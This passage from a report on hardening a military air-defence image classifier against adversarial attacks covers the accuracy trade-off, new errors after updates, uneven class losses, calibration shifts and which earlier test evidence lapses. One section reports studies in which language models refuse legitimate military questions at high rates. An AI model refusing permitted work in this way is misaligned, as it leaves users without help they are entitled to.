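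An example from the same work shows how the two terms can conflict. In it, a line consists of stripes of width ε, and neighbouring stripes have opposite labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker with budget ε can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both measures, so a large β favours it.

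To see the effect on images, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and a budget of about 8, then attacked each model with a 20-step search. The table shows five of these models.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy means losing much more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 4 to 5 added only 0.4 points and lost 1.2. A developer who tunes β for the best robust score will therefore lose more clean accuracy in the last increases than they gain in robust accuracy. A buyer who cares about both should ask which β the developer chose and why.

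On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points across the full range of weights, from 99.41% to 99.16%, probably because the task is easier. That is still five times the margin the air-defence classifier would have if its true failure rate were 1 in 2,000.

These results describe the trade-off for one network on each of two datasets, using one family of training objectives. They cannot show whether a different method would produce a model that is better on both measures.

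### The case that a better model exists

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict is not inherent in image classification. It is inherent only if inputs from different classes lie close together relative to the attacker's budget, as they do in the striped line. So they measured how close real images from different classes come to each other, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value.

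In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were about 54 apart on a 0-to-255 scale. An attacker with a budget of 8 can make two images identical only if they are within 16 of each other. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the smallest distance was about 24 after the researchers set aside three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. MNIST and a subset of ImageNet also had gaps well above twice the usual budget.

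They then proved that when classes are this far apart, a perfect classifier exists. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier assigns each new input to the class with the nearest possible member. An ordinary input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attacker with a budget below r can only move it to a point that is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier is right on every ordinary input and every attacked one.

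Yang and colleagues also respond to Tsipras and colleagues, whose artificial task breaks the separation condition because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its bell curves overlap. The theorem also applies only when the budget is at least as large as the distance between the centres of the two classes' weak features, but the usual budgets for images are much smaller than the gaps between classes.

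This is a strong reply for the benchmarks, but it may not hold for other data. Building the perfect classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, and developers have only samples. A wide gap between sampled dogs and sampled cats is also weak evidence of a wide gap between all dogs and all cats, because even two photographs of different dogs usually differ a great deal at some pixel. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the full distribution, and warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security. A distant drone and a distant bird may each fill only a few pixels, and nobody has shown that such images are well separated.

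### Too little data, or poor use of it

If a better model exists, training must be failing to find it. Yang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the problem is applying what the network has learned to new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and about 93% under attack, so it had ample capacity to be accurate and robust on images it had seen. On new images, it classified 83.5% correctly, and 43.5% under attack.

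They tried to narrow this difference with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. On SVHN, the best clean accuracy among the robust models with dropout was 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the best was 86.4%, compared with 93.9%. Dropout therefore recovered much of the loss on the easier dataset but little of it on the harder one. On MNIST, their larger network lost no accuracy. It scored 99.59% with TRADES and 99.51% with ordinary training, a difference of eight images in 10,000.

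Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave a theoretical reason to suspect a shortage of data. They studied two classes that form clouds around opposite centres in d dimensions, with the noise set so that one labelled example is enough to classify 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. If an attacker can change the value in each dimension by up to a fixed amount, the number of examples needed to resist the attack grows roughly with the square root of d, and they proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. The square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 1,000 for an image with a million values. The theorem leaves constants unspecified, so these numbers show how the need for data grows, not how many images to collect.

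The need for extra training data also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial task, whose features take only two values, Schmidt and colleagues found that a simple rounding step removed this need. They suggest that this is why robustness is easy to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasizes that the amount of training data limits robust classification.

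Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is about robust accuracy, so it does not explain why clean accuracy should fall. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correct training examples can lower a model's clean accuracy, even when a perfect model exists and the data contain no noise.

Their simplest case has two unknown weights. Suppose the true output is 1 times the first input plus 0 times the second, and the training data contain no information about either weight. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. Then a correct example is added in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight's error falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second's rises from 0 to 0.5. If the second input varies much more than the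 first in ordinary use, the overall error increases. With ten times the variance, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75 (in units of the first input's variance).

Attacked images may have a similar effect on a neural network. Each one carries the correct label, but the way the network fits it can cause errors on other images. With enough data, the network has fewer ways to fit the training images and still get others wrong. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images, and they suggest it might disappear with unlimited data.

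Tsipras and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were few, more so on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and began to reduce it as the training set grew. Both findings could hold if the loss first appears and later shrinks as data are added. But neither experiment used more data than a public benchmark contains, so the claim that the gap would vanish is an extrapolation.

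Raghunathan and colleagues also studied a remedy called robust self-training. Developers train an ordinary model, use it to label a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and then train a robust model to stay close to those labels. The researchers prove that this method does not reduce ordinary accuracy in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set. However, that comparison is with another hardened model, not an ordinary one. Yang and colleagues found that a version using only labelled data did not close the gap with ordinary training.

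### Two recent attempts to recover the loss

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, blame the training objective. They compared a hardened model's raw output scores on ordinary images and on attacked versions of the same images. The scores changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They conclude that adversarial training has already made the model's scores stable enough on the difficult images, and that the problem is a misplaced decision boundary. Their method, RPAT, adds a term to the objective that encourages the scores for an image halfway between the ordinary and attacked versions to be halfway between the scores for those two versions.

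*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier work, examined training images near the boundary, defined as those whose classification an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual budget. Changing the strength of the attacks on these images during training affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. The paper's method therefore uses weaker attacks on them. It also blends attacked versions of two variants of the same image, and trains the model to give the blend an output midway between its outputs on the unattacked variants.

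Both teams used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with a budget of 8 and report averages of three runs. The table gives their clean accuracies for ResNet-18, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack in brackets. Neither team's results table includes an ordinarily trained network, so the first column of scores comes from Hou and Liu's unhardened ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | With RPAT | Robust Alignment |
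|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 82.9% (46.7%) | 83.2% (48.0%) | 83.7% (47.9%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 56.6% (25.0%) | 58.2% (24.9%) | 58.5% (25.7%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.4% | 46.3% (17.1%) | 47.7% (17.8%) | 46.8% (17.9%) |

At best, the two methods recover about a tenth of the lost accuracy. The better method on each dataset raises accuracy by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but the networks remain 11 to 17 points below ordinarily trained ones. Different training recipes could shift these figures by a point or so, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

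The gains are also uneven. When Wang and Liu added RPAT to the MART variant on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, Robust Alignment had lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100 (59.9% against 60.0%), and on Tiny-ImageNet it was 1.8 points below TRADES. The strongest version of RPAT, on the even larger WideResNet-34-10, reached 87.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 95.3% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for the same architecture with ordinary training.

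Confining hardening to a part of the network that ordinary accuracy does not need looks difficult. In their sparse fine-tuning work, which still calls the trade-off persistent, Wang and colleagues took a hardened vision transformer and set to zero the 5% of weights that adversarial training had pushed hardest to change. Robust accuracy fell from 43.6% to 3.7%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 29.8%. Zeroing a random 5% left clean accuracy at 81.8%. Deleting weights is a crude test, but it suggests that the weights that matter most for robustness also contribute much to ordinary accuracy.

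### What a programme can assume before it tests

The dispute involves two questions: whether a model that is both accurate and robust exists for a given task, and whether present methods can find it. Tsipras et al. and Yang et al. give opposite answers to the first question because they assume different data, so both proofs can be correct. For a military programme, the answer depends on its sensor, classes and budget.

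Before hardening a model, a programme can partly check whether the loss is unavoidable. If an image of a drone and an image of a bird differ by no more than twice the attacker's budget at every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can label that picture correctly in both cases. If such pairs are common, the programme should assume that no developer can give it both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy under that threat model. It would then have to change the task, for example by justifying a smaller budget, identifying vehicles at closer range, or adding a second sensor that the attacker cannot easily influence, which would serve as a more reliable strong feature. Finding no close pairs would be less informative, because the sample may have missed them.

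Even if a suitable model exists, the programme can't assume that its developers will find it. On every dataset harder than MNIST and SVHN, the methods compared here left a gap of several points or more, except for some of the robust models on Yang and colleagues' ImageNet subset. That subset had a budget of only about 1, and the best of those models lost 1.2 points. It is therefore sensible to assume that hardening will reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat. Comparing the hardened model's accuracy on training images with its accuracy on new ones would help to show whether more data is worth buying. A model that does well on training images but badly on new ones probably needs more data or better training.

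The programme has to test the weights the developers have produced whichever view is right, because a proof that a good classifier exists does not show that those weights provide one. If the classifier fails, the explanation for the lost accuracy helps the programme decide what to do next. More data and better training are worth trying if a good model exists, but they waste money if the sensor's images do not allow one.

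## What else changes on ordinary inputs when average accuracy barely moves?

Clean accuracy is an average over a whole test set, so two models with the same score can get different images wrong. After hardening, a model may do worse on one type of vehicle or in one kind of weather, while gains on other inputs keep the average steady. Its confidence scores may also shift, or it may miss a small detail that matters. Researchers did most of the relevant experiments between 2019 and 2024 on networks that are now dated, though there is newer work on differences between classes and on language models.

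### New errors at the same accuracy

A replacement model can get inputs wrong that the old model got right. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) counted these new errors, which they call negative flips, after ordinary retraining. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are corrections and half are new errors, replacing one copy with the other creates new errors on 5.2% of images.

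Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, made similar comparisons between seven already hardened CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, measuring what happens when one replaces another. The table shows two updates from Yan and colleagues and four from Angioni and colleagues. iNaturalist is a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

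| Update | Error before | Error after | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary, ImageNet | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Ordinary to ordinary, iNaturalist | 40.69% | 41.06% | 7.77% |
| Hardened to hardened, CIFAR-10 | 12.97% | 12.89% | 4.09% |
| Hardened to hardened, CIFAR-10 | 15.48% | 14.66% | 3.85% |
| Hardened to hardened, CIFAR-10 | 12.89% | 10.31% | 2.39% |
| Hardened to hardened, CIFAR-10 | 14.68% | 10.31% | 1.35% |

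In the third row, the error rate fell slightly, yet about one image in 25 went from right to wrong. Even a large improvement did not prevent new errors. Angioni and colleagues say they used 2,000 test images, but 2,000 images cannot give a rate of exactly 4.09%, so the clean figures probably come from the full test set of 10,000.

The old and new models share many of their errors. If their errors in the first row were unrelated, the old model would be right and the new one wrong on about 21% of images (0.698 × 0.303). The measured rate is less than a third of that, presumably because some images are hard for both models.

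Neither team compared an ordinary model with its own hardened version. Developers who start from the accepted weights, as in the air-defence example, might preserve more of the old answers than developers who start afresh. But adversarial training also changes the training objective, which could change more of those answers. If clean accuracy falls by 11 points, as it did for one of Hou and Liu's networks, the hardened model must get at least 11% of images wrong that the original got right.

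Attack results change in the same way. Angioni and colleagues replaced a hardened model with a more robust one. On roughly 2% to 6% of all test images, the new model failed under attack where the old one had not.

### Uneven losses across classes

Hardening often reduces accuracy most on the classes that already had high error rates. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks of budget 8. Every class in CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the differences between classes. The table shows the two classes with the highest error rates after ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

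| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, hardened | Increase in points | Hardened error as a multiple of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The hardened model's average error was 15.5%, but its error rates for cats and cars were not close to that average. Adversarial training also gave the least protection to the classes that were hard to classify. Under attack, the hardened model still got 82.7% of cats wrong, compared with 34.3% of cars.

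Cats lost far more points than cars, but the error rate for cars grew by a slightly larger factor (last column). The error rate of a nearly perfect class can therefore grow by a large factor even when the class loses relatively few points, and a strict limit leaves little room for such growth.

Xu and colleagues show that the effect can occur without a drop in average accuracy, using two classes whose values form bell curves around opposite centres. One class is more scattered and therefore harder to classify. If the centres are at −3 and +3, with standard deviations of 1 for the easy class and 2 for the hard one, the best ordinary boundary misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 3.0% of the hard class.

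If an attacker can move any value by up to 0.6, robust training has to separate the classes as if their centres were at −2.4 and +2.4, which moves the best boundary towards the hard class. On unaltered values, the error rate falls to 0.7% for the easy class and rises to 3.9% for the hard class. The average rises only from 2.1% to 2.3%.

The classes at risk may be fairly predictable. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, compared accuracy by class across several datasets and network designs. Different networks trained on the same image collection tended to be less accurate on the same classes. On ImageNet, an ordinary and a hardened ResNet-50 also had similar patterns of accuracy across classes, but the gaps between classes were generally larger in the hardened one. Benz and colleagues suggest that accuracy is low on a class when another class looks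 very similar, as with cats and dogs.

More recent methods have reduced the imbalance without removing it. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many training methods designed to protect the weakest classes, and proposes a way to score each class's robustness without running attacks. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that cats and deer were still the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes under attack. Its method improved robust accuracy considerably for both, but slightly lowered it for some of the strong classes. That comparison covers only attacked images, so it does not show how much such methods even out errors on ordinary ones.

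### Weather and image quality

Adversarial training can make a model better at handling grainy images and worse at handling fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested ordinary and hardened versions of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of simulated damage, each at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy for some kinds of damage, averaged over the five levels. Shot noise resembles the grain in pictures taken in poor light.

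| Condition | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged images | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Brightness change | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Contrast change | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Average over all 15 kinds of damage | 77.3% | 81.0% |

The hardened model did better on eight kinds of damage and worse on seven. Fog was the only kind on which it lost more accuracy than it did on undamaged images. The average loss for contrast was smaller, but it may depend heavily on severity. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier test in which adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe contrast setting.

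Even the direction of the overall change depends on how testers summarise it. Average accuracy across the 15 kinds of damage rose by almost four points. But when Yin and colleagues divided the hardened model's error on each kind by the ordinary model's error, the ratios averaged 1.08, which means the hardened model did worse by this measure. The second measure gives more weight to conditions in which the ordinary model rarely failed. In fog, for example, the error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7.

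Yin and colleagues explain these results through spatial frequency. An image contains fine patterns, such as grain and sharp edges, and broad ones, such as the gradual change from a bright sky to a dark horizon. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on fine patterns and more on broad ones. Noise mostly disturbs the fine patterns, so the hardened model makes fewer errors on noisy images. Fog and changes in contrast disturb the broad patterns that the hardened model now depends on.

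To test this explanation, they added noise of the same total size at different frequencies. The ordinary model had less than half the hardened model's error rate when the noise contained only the broadest patterns, but the hardened model did much better when it contained only the finest.

The explanation is incomplete. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on images with noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. This should have helped with fog, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Training on a varied set of image changes, none of which were attacks, worked better and raised average accuracy in fog to 94.6%.

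Some later results look less alarming. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, 2022) tested 20 hardened networks on damaged ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on these fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on undamaged ones, which suggests that image damage added no extra loss on average. The result combines many kinds of damage, so it could still hide a large loss in one of them.

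A list of risky conditions compiled for one hardening method may not apply to another. Motion blur hardly affected Yin and colleagues' hardened model, but it sharply lowered the confidence of the car detector that Wang, Lau and colleagues had hardened without adversarial training.

### Backgrounds and other incidental cues

Image classifiers often use the background as a clue, because boats usually appear on water and cows on grass. In experiments by Moayeri and colleagues, hardening often increased such shortcuts, though it might have been expected to reduce them. They compared 20 hardened versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with ordinary versions. Half of the hardened networks were trained with a limit on how much an attack could change each pixel, and half with a limit on the total change to the image.

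In one test, researchers cut objects out of photographs and placed them on new backgrounds. One set of images used backgrounds from photographs of the same class, and the other used backgrounds from random photographs. The drop in accuracy from the first set to the second shows how much a model relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten networks with a whole-image budget had a larger drop than the ordinary ones, as did five of the ten with a per-pixel budget. One hardened ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its starting accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

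A second test used pictures of land birds and water birds. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network on images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time, then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap was larger than in the ordinary version for all ten networks with a whole-image budget and for six of the ten with a per-pixel budget.

Moayeri and colleagues explain this with a model that has a few features that determine the answer and others that only tend to accompany it. If the model uses only the first group, an attacker with a limit on the total change to the image can concentrate all of that change on those features. Using the incidental features as well forces the attacker to spread the change more thinly. An attacker with a separate limit for each pixel can change every feature without having to change any of them less, so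 incidental features help the model only if they are too strong to be reversed within that limit.

In an air-defence camera's images, a small adversarial perturbation could blur the outline of a distant drone, which covers only a few pixels, but it could not turn the forest behind the drone into open sky. If hostile drones appeared mostly over forest in the training images, adversarial training might therefore strengthen the association between forest and hostile drones.

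Relying on the shortcut could even raise a model's score on an attack test. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly so that the colour helped to predict the class. Networks trained on images with a stronger link between tint and class had higher accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same link. Testers who record all their images at one site could therefore mistake reliance on local scenery for robustness.

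### Confidence scores and alert thresholds

A classifier normally gives each class a score between 0 and 1 and chooses the class with the highest score. That highest score is its confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it is right on about 90% of the images where its confidence is 0.9.

Many systems raise an alert only when a score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the air-defence system shows an object to the operator only if its score for "hostile drone" is at least 0.90. One drone scores 0.97 before hardening and 0.85 afterwards. The label is still correct, so clean accuracy stays the same, but the system no longer shows the drone to the operator.

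Hardened image classifiers tend to give lower confidence scores. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found this pattern across many models, and reports that the hardened models' confidence can help to reject wrong answers on ordinary images. But in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier was underconfident on ordinary images and gave more false negatives, while the ordinary one was overconfident and gave more false positives.

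Scores can also move the other way. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compares classifiers that sort text into two classes. Average confidence on ordinary text was 97.08% for the baseline and 99.97% for an adversarially trained version. Another version, with lowered scores, had an average confidence of almost exactly 50%, even though about 89% of its labels were right. With a threshold of 0.90, that version would raise almost no alerts.

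A threshold that suited the old weights is therefore unlikely to suit the new ones. Developers can usually choose a new threshold, but they need data from outside the test set to do so. The buyer also has to decide whether a correct label with a score too low to raise an alert counts as a failure, because the limit of 1 in 1,000 wrong labels does not cover that case.

### Small changes that matter

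Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when an image changes within the budget. That is the right behaviour only if no such change alters the correct answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) described attacks in which the attacker alters what the image shows but the model keeps its old answer. Models hardened against ordinary attacks were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended models.

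*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested hardened models on handwritten digits from MNIST. The researchers made small edits that turned one digit into another, then asked people to label the results. Leading hardened models disagreed with the people on many of these images, and more robust models disagreed more often. Even models trained to resist only very small changes were more vulnerable to these edits than undefended models.

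These images were deliberately edited, so the experiment does not give an error rate for ordinary use. But similar pairs could occur naturally. Suppose a drone carries a weapon under its body, and haze leaves the weapon only 6 units darker than the sky on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 units could erase the weapon. The model would then be trained to label as "armed" an image that looks the same as an ordinary picture of an unarmed drone. It cannot do that and also label the unarmed drone correctly.

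If armed drones are rare in the training data, ignoring the weapon might even be the easiest solution for the model to learn, because it causes few errors in training. Clean accuracy would hardly change, but the model would no longer distinguish armed drones from unarmed ones, which matters a great deal to the operator.

### Refusals by military language models

Developers harden language models against manipulative prompts by training them to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. A model trained this way may also refuse legitimate military questions, because they too mention weapons and killing. Such a refusal leaves the user without help, even though it is not a wrong answer in the usual sense.

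*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse realistic military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that they thought a model might consider unsafe. The researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones, then used another model to sort the responses that contained typical refusal phrases. Among the public models, outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Some models also gave evasive answers, at rates of up to 21.3%.

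The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops military language models, and therefore have a commercial interest in the problem. The questions were chosen because models were likely to refuse them, so the rates do not show how often models would refuse a soldier's questions in normal use. DeepSeek R1 refused only 8.9% of 1,500 variations that other models had written from the same questions.

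Training a model on military material did not necessarily reduce refusals much. EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. Turning on step-by-step reasoning, which has no obvious connection to military use, raised Grok 4.1 Fast's refusal rate from 41.6% to 83.3%.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the two ARMOR projects described earlier, uses multiple-choice questions based on military doctrine. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none of them, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger refusals in some models, even when the prompt supplied the rules of engagement. DeepSeek R1's refusals are surprising because it was the least likely of the public models to refuse the veterans' questions. The researchers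 may have used a smaller version, since the benchmark groups it with smaller models. The two sets of questions also differ, and a model that rarely refuses one set may refuse the other more often.

The two teams' results show that refusals are common and vary widely. But neither team tested the same model before and after hardening, so the results don't show how many refusals hardening caused. To find out, a military buyer would have to put the same legitimate questions to both versions of a model and count the ones that only the hardened version refuses.

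### What to check first in the air-defence classifier

The overall failure rate could stay within the buyer's limit of 0.1% while the classifier becomes much worse at recognising one type of aircraft. Suppose fixed-wing drones make up 2% of presentations, and the old classifier failed on 0.05% of every type. If hardening raises the failure rate for fixed-wing drones to 2%, or one in 50, and leaves the others unchanged, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 2%, or 0.089%, which is still within the limit.

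Testers should start with the pairs of types that look most alike from a distance, such as small drones and birds, or hostile and friendly drones with similar airframes. The old classifier's mistakes would normally identify these pairs, but it made no mistakes in its 2,995 trials, so testers can look at which wrong label came second and how close its score was to the winning one. They should separately examine pairs that differ only by a small feature, such as a weapon or a marking, at the longest range at which the sensor can still show that feature.

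Among weather conditions, testers should check fog and haze first, then low contrast at dawn and dusk. They should also test motion blur early, because the air-defence camera follows fast objects. If 3% of presentations occur in fog, a random sample of 2,995 would contain only about 90 foggy ones. Even if the model labelled all 90 correctly, testers could conclude only that its failure rate in fog is below about 1 in 30, so they need extra foggy images to detect a smaller loss. Within each condition, they should compare the same types of drone over sky, forest, water and buildings, especially in combinations that were rare in training.

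The alert threshold is the easiest item to check, because testers can run both versions of the classifier on existing recordings. They should count the hostile drones that scored at least 0.90 with the old weights but score below that with the new ones, whether or not the label has changed. They should also count the birds and friendly aircraft that scored below 0.90 with the old weights but reach it with the new ones, since lowering the threshold to recover missed drones could also cause more false alarms for the operator.

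## Which earlier test results stop applying after hardening?

When testers run the old and the hardened classifier on the same ordinary inputs, each input falls into one of four groups.

| | Hardened model right | Hardened model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | Both right | New error |
| **Old model wrong** | Repaired error | Shared error |

Yan and colleagues use the same division and call the repaired errors positive flips. The old model fails on the repaired and shared errors, and the hardened model fails on the new and shared errors. Subtracting one total from the other removes the shared errors, which gives

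new failure probability = old failure probability + rate of new errors − rate of repaired errors

where each rate is a share of all inputs in the operational profile. The equation holds for any change to a model, because it only counts outcomes.

A small change in accuracy can therefore accompany a much larger change in which inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose the old model gets 400 of 10,000 recorded inputs wrong and the hardened model gets 450 wrong, so accuracy falls from 96.0% to 95.5%. The hardened model could have made 50 new errors and repaired none of the old ones, or it could have made 200 new errors and repaired 150 old ones. In the second case, 350 inputs have changed between right and wrong, seven times the net increase of 50 errors.

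Angioni and colleagues saw a similar result when they replaced one hardened CIFAR-10 model with another. The error rate fell from 13.14% to 12.89%, but 3.58% of images were new errors, which the old model had classified correctly, so the new model must have corrected the old model's errors on another 3.83%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the rate of new errors by the new model's total error rate to find what share of its errors the update caused. For the CIFAR-10 replacement, that share is 28%.

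Even a gain in accuracy does not rule out new errors. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) describes a network that helps align devices that steer stray particles out of an accelerator's beam. Further training on attacked inputs raised its accuracy on clean inputs by 0.4%, perhaps because the original training data were sparse and the attacked inputs added variety. This gain reflects the errors fixed minus the errors introduced, so the training could have introduced no new errors or many.

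### What the old acceptance test still limits

The air-defence classifier's 2,995 failure-free trials showed, with 95% confidence, that the old model fails on at most 0.1% of ordinary presentations. Hardening can therefore correct errors on at most 0.1% of them. But the test sets no useful limit on new errors, because these can occur on any presentation the old model got right, and those make up at least 99.9% of the total.

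The hardened model's failure probability is therefore at least the rate of new errors, and at most 0.1 percentage points higher. If hardening raises the failure probability from 0.05% to 1.05%, at least 95% of the hardened model's errors are new.

When a classifier is this accurate, hardening can fix only a few old errors, so those fixes can offset only a few new ones. Suppose the old model's errors were all birds labelled as hostile drones. The hardened model might label all of those birds correctly but label an equal number of hostile drones as birds. Its failure probability would be unchanged and it would still meet the buyer's requirement, but the unit would now miss drones instead of reacting to birds.

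### Sorting the old evidence

After hardening, a test result no longer applies if testers calculated it from the classifier's outputs. If they tested people or equipment that use those outputs, they need to check the result again. Results that didn't depend on the outputs still apply.

| Evidence gathered with the old model | After hardening | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Lapses | The test did not limit new errors |
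| Results by vehicle type or weather | Lapses | New errors may concentrate in one group |
| Alert thresholds | Lapses | Hardening can shift confidence scores |
| Tracking | Recheck | Errors may now persist from frame to frame |
| Sensor fusion | Recheck | The scores may carry a different weight |
| Operator workload and trust | Recheck | Alerts and errors may follow a new pattern |
| Runtime monitors | Recheck | Their idea of normal came from the old model |
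| Sensor and airframe tests | Survives | The hardware is the same |
| Recorded inputs and correct labels | Survives | They describe the world, not the model |
| Test procedures | Survives | Testers can apply them to any version |

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, notes that performance could change significantly with every update to a fielded model. It calls for regression testing after retraining, which means repeating earlier tests to check whether what worked before still works.

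The acceptance test provided only weak evidence about individual vehicle types. Fixed-wing drones made up 2% of presentations and appeared only about 60 times, enough to show that the model's failure rate on them was below about 1 in 20. The new-error equation also applies within each type, so even that bound cannot be carried over to the hardened model.

Conventional equipment can move from component tests to integration tests and then to operational trials without returning to an earlier stage. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that AI systems cannot, because the model can change along the way. The items marked "recheck" in the table are the easiest to forget, because nobody has altered the tracker, the fusion software or the operator's console.

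A tracker follows a vehicle from frame to frame, and may use the classifier's labels to decide whether two sightings are of the same vehicle. It tolerates scattered errors better than long runs of them. Suppose the tracker takes a majority vote over five frames, and the classifier gets one frame in ten wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If each error has a cause, such as fog, that affects all five frames alike, the vote is wrong 10% of the time. Hardening could make errors more or less likely to occur together without changing the classifier's accuracy on single frames.

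Fusion software combines the camera classifier's score with that of another sensor, such as radar. A simple version converts each score into odds and multiplies them. If hardening lowers a hostile drone's score from 0.97 to 0.85, its odds fall from about 32 to 1 to less than 6 to 1. If the radar's odds are 10 to 1 against a hostile drone, the combined odds change from about 3 to 1 in favour to nearly 2 to 1 against, so the combined system mislabels the drone even though the classifier still labels it correctly.

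Operators' workload depends on how many alerts they receive. If 2,000 birds cross the sensor's view each day and the share that cause false alerts rises from 0.05% to 1.05%, the operator gets 21 false alerts a day instead of one. Operators' trust depends on which errors they have learned to expect. Someone who knows that the old classifier confused gulls with small drones will double-check gulls, but has no reason to do the same for an object type that only the hardened model gets wrong.

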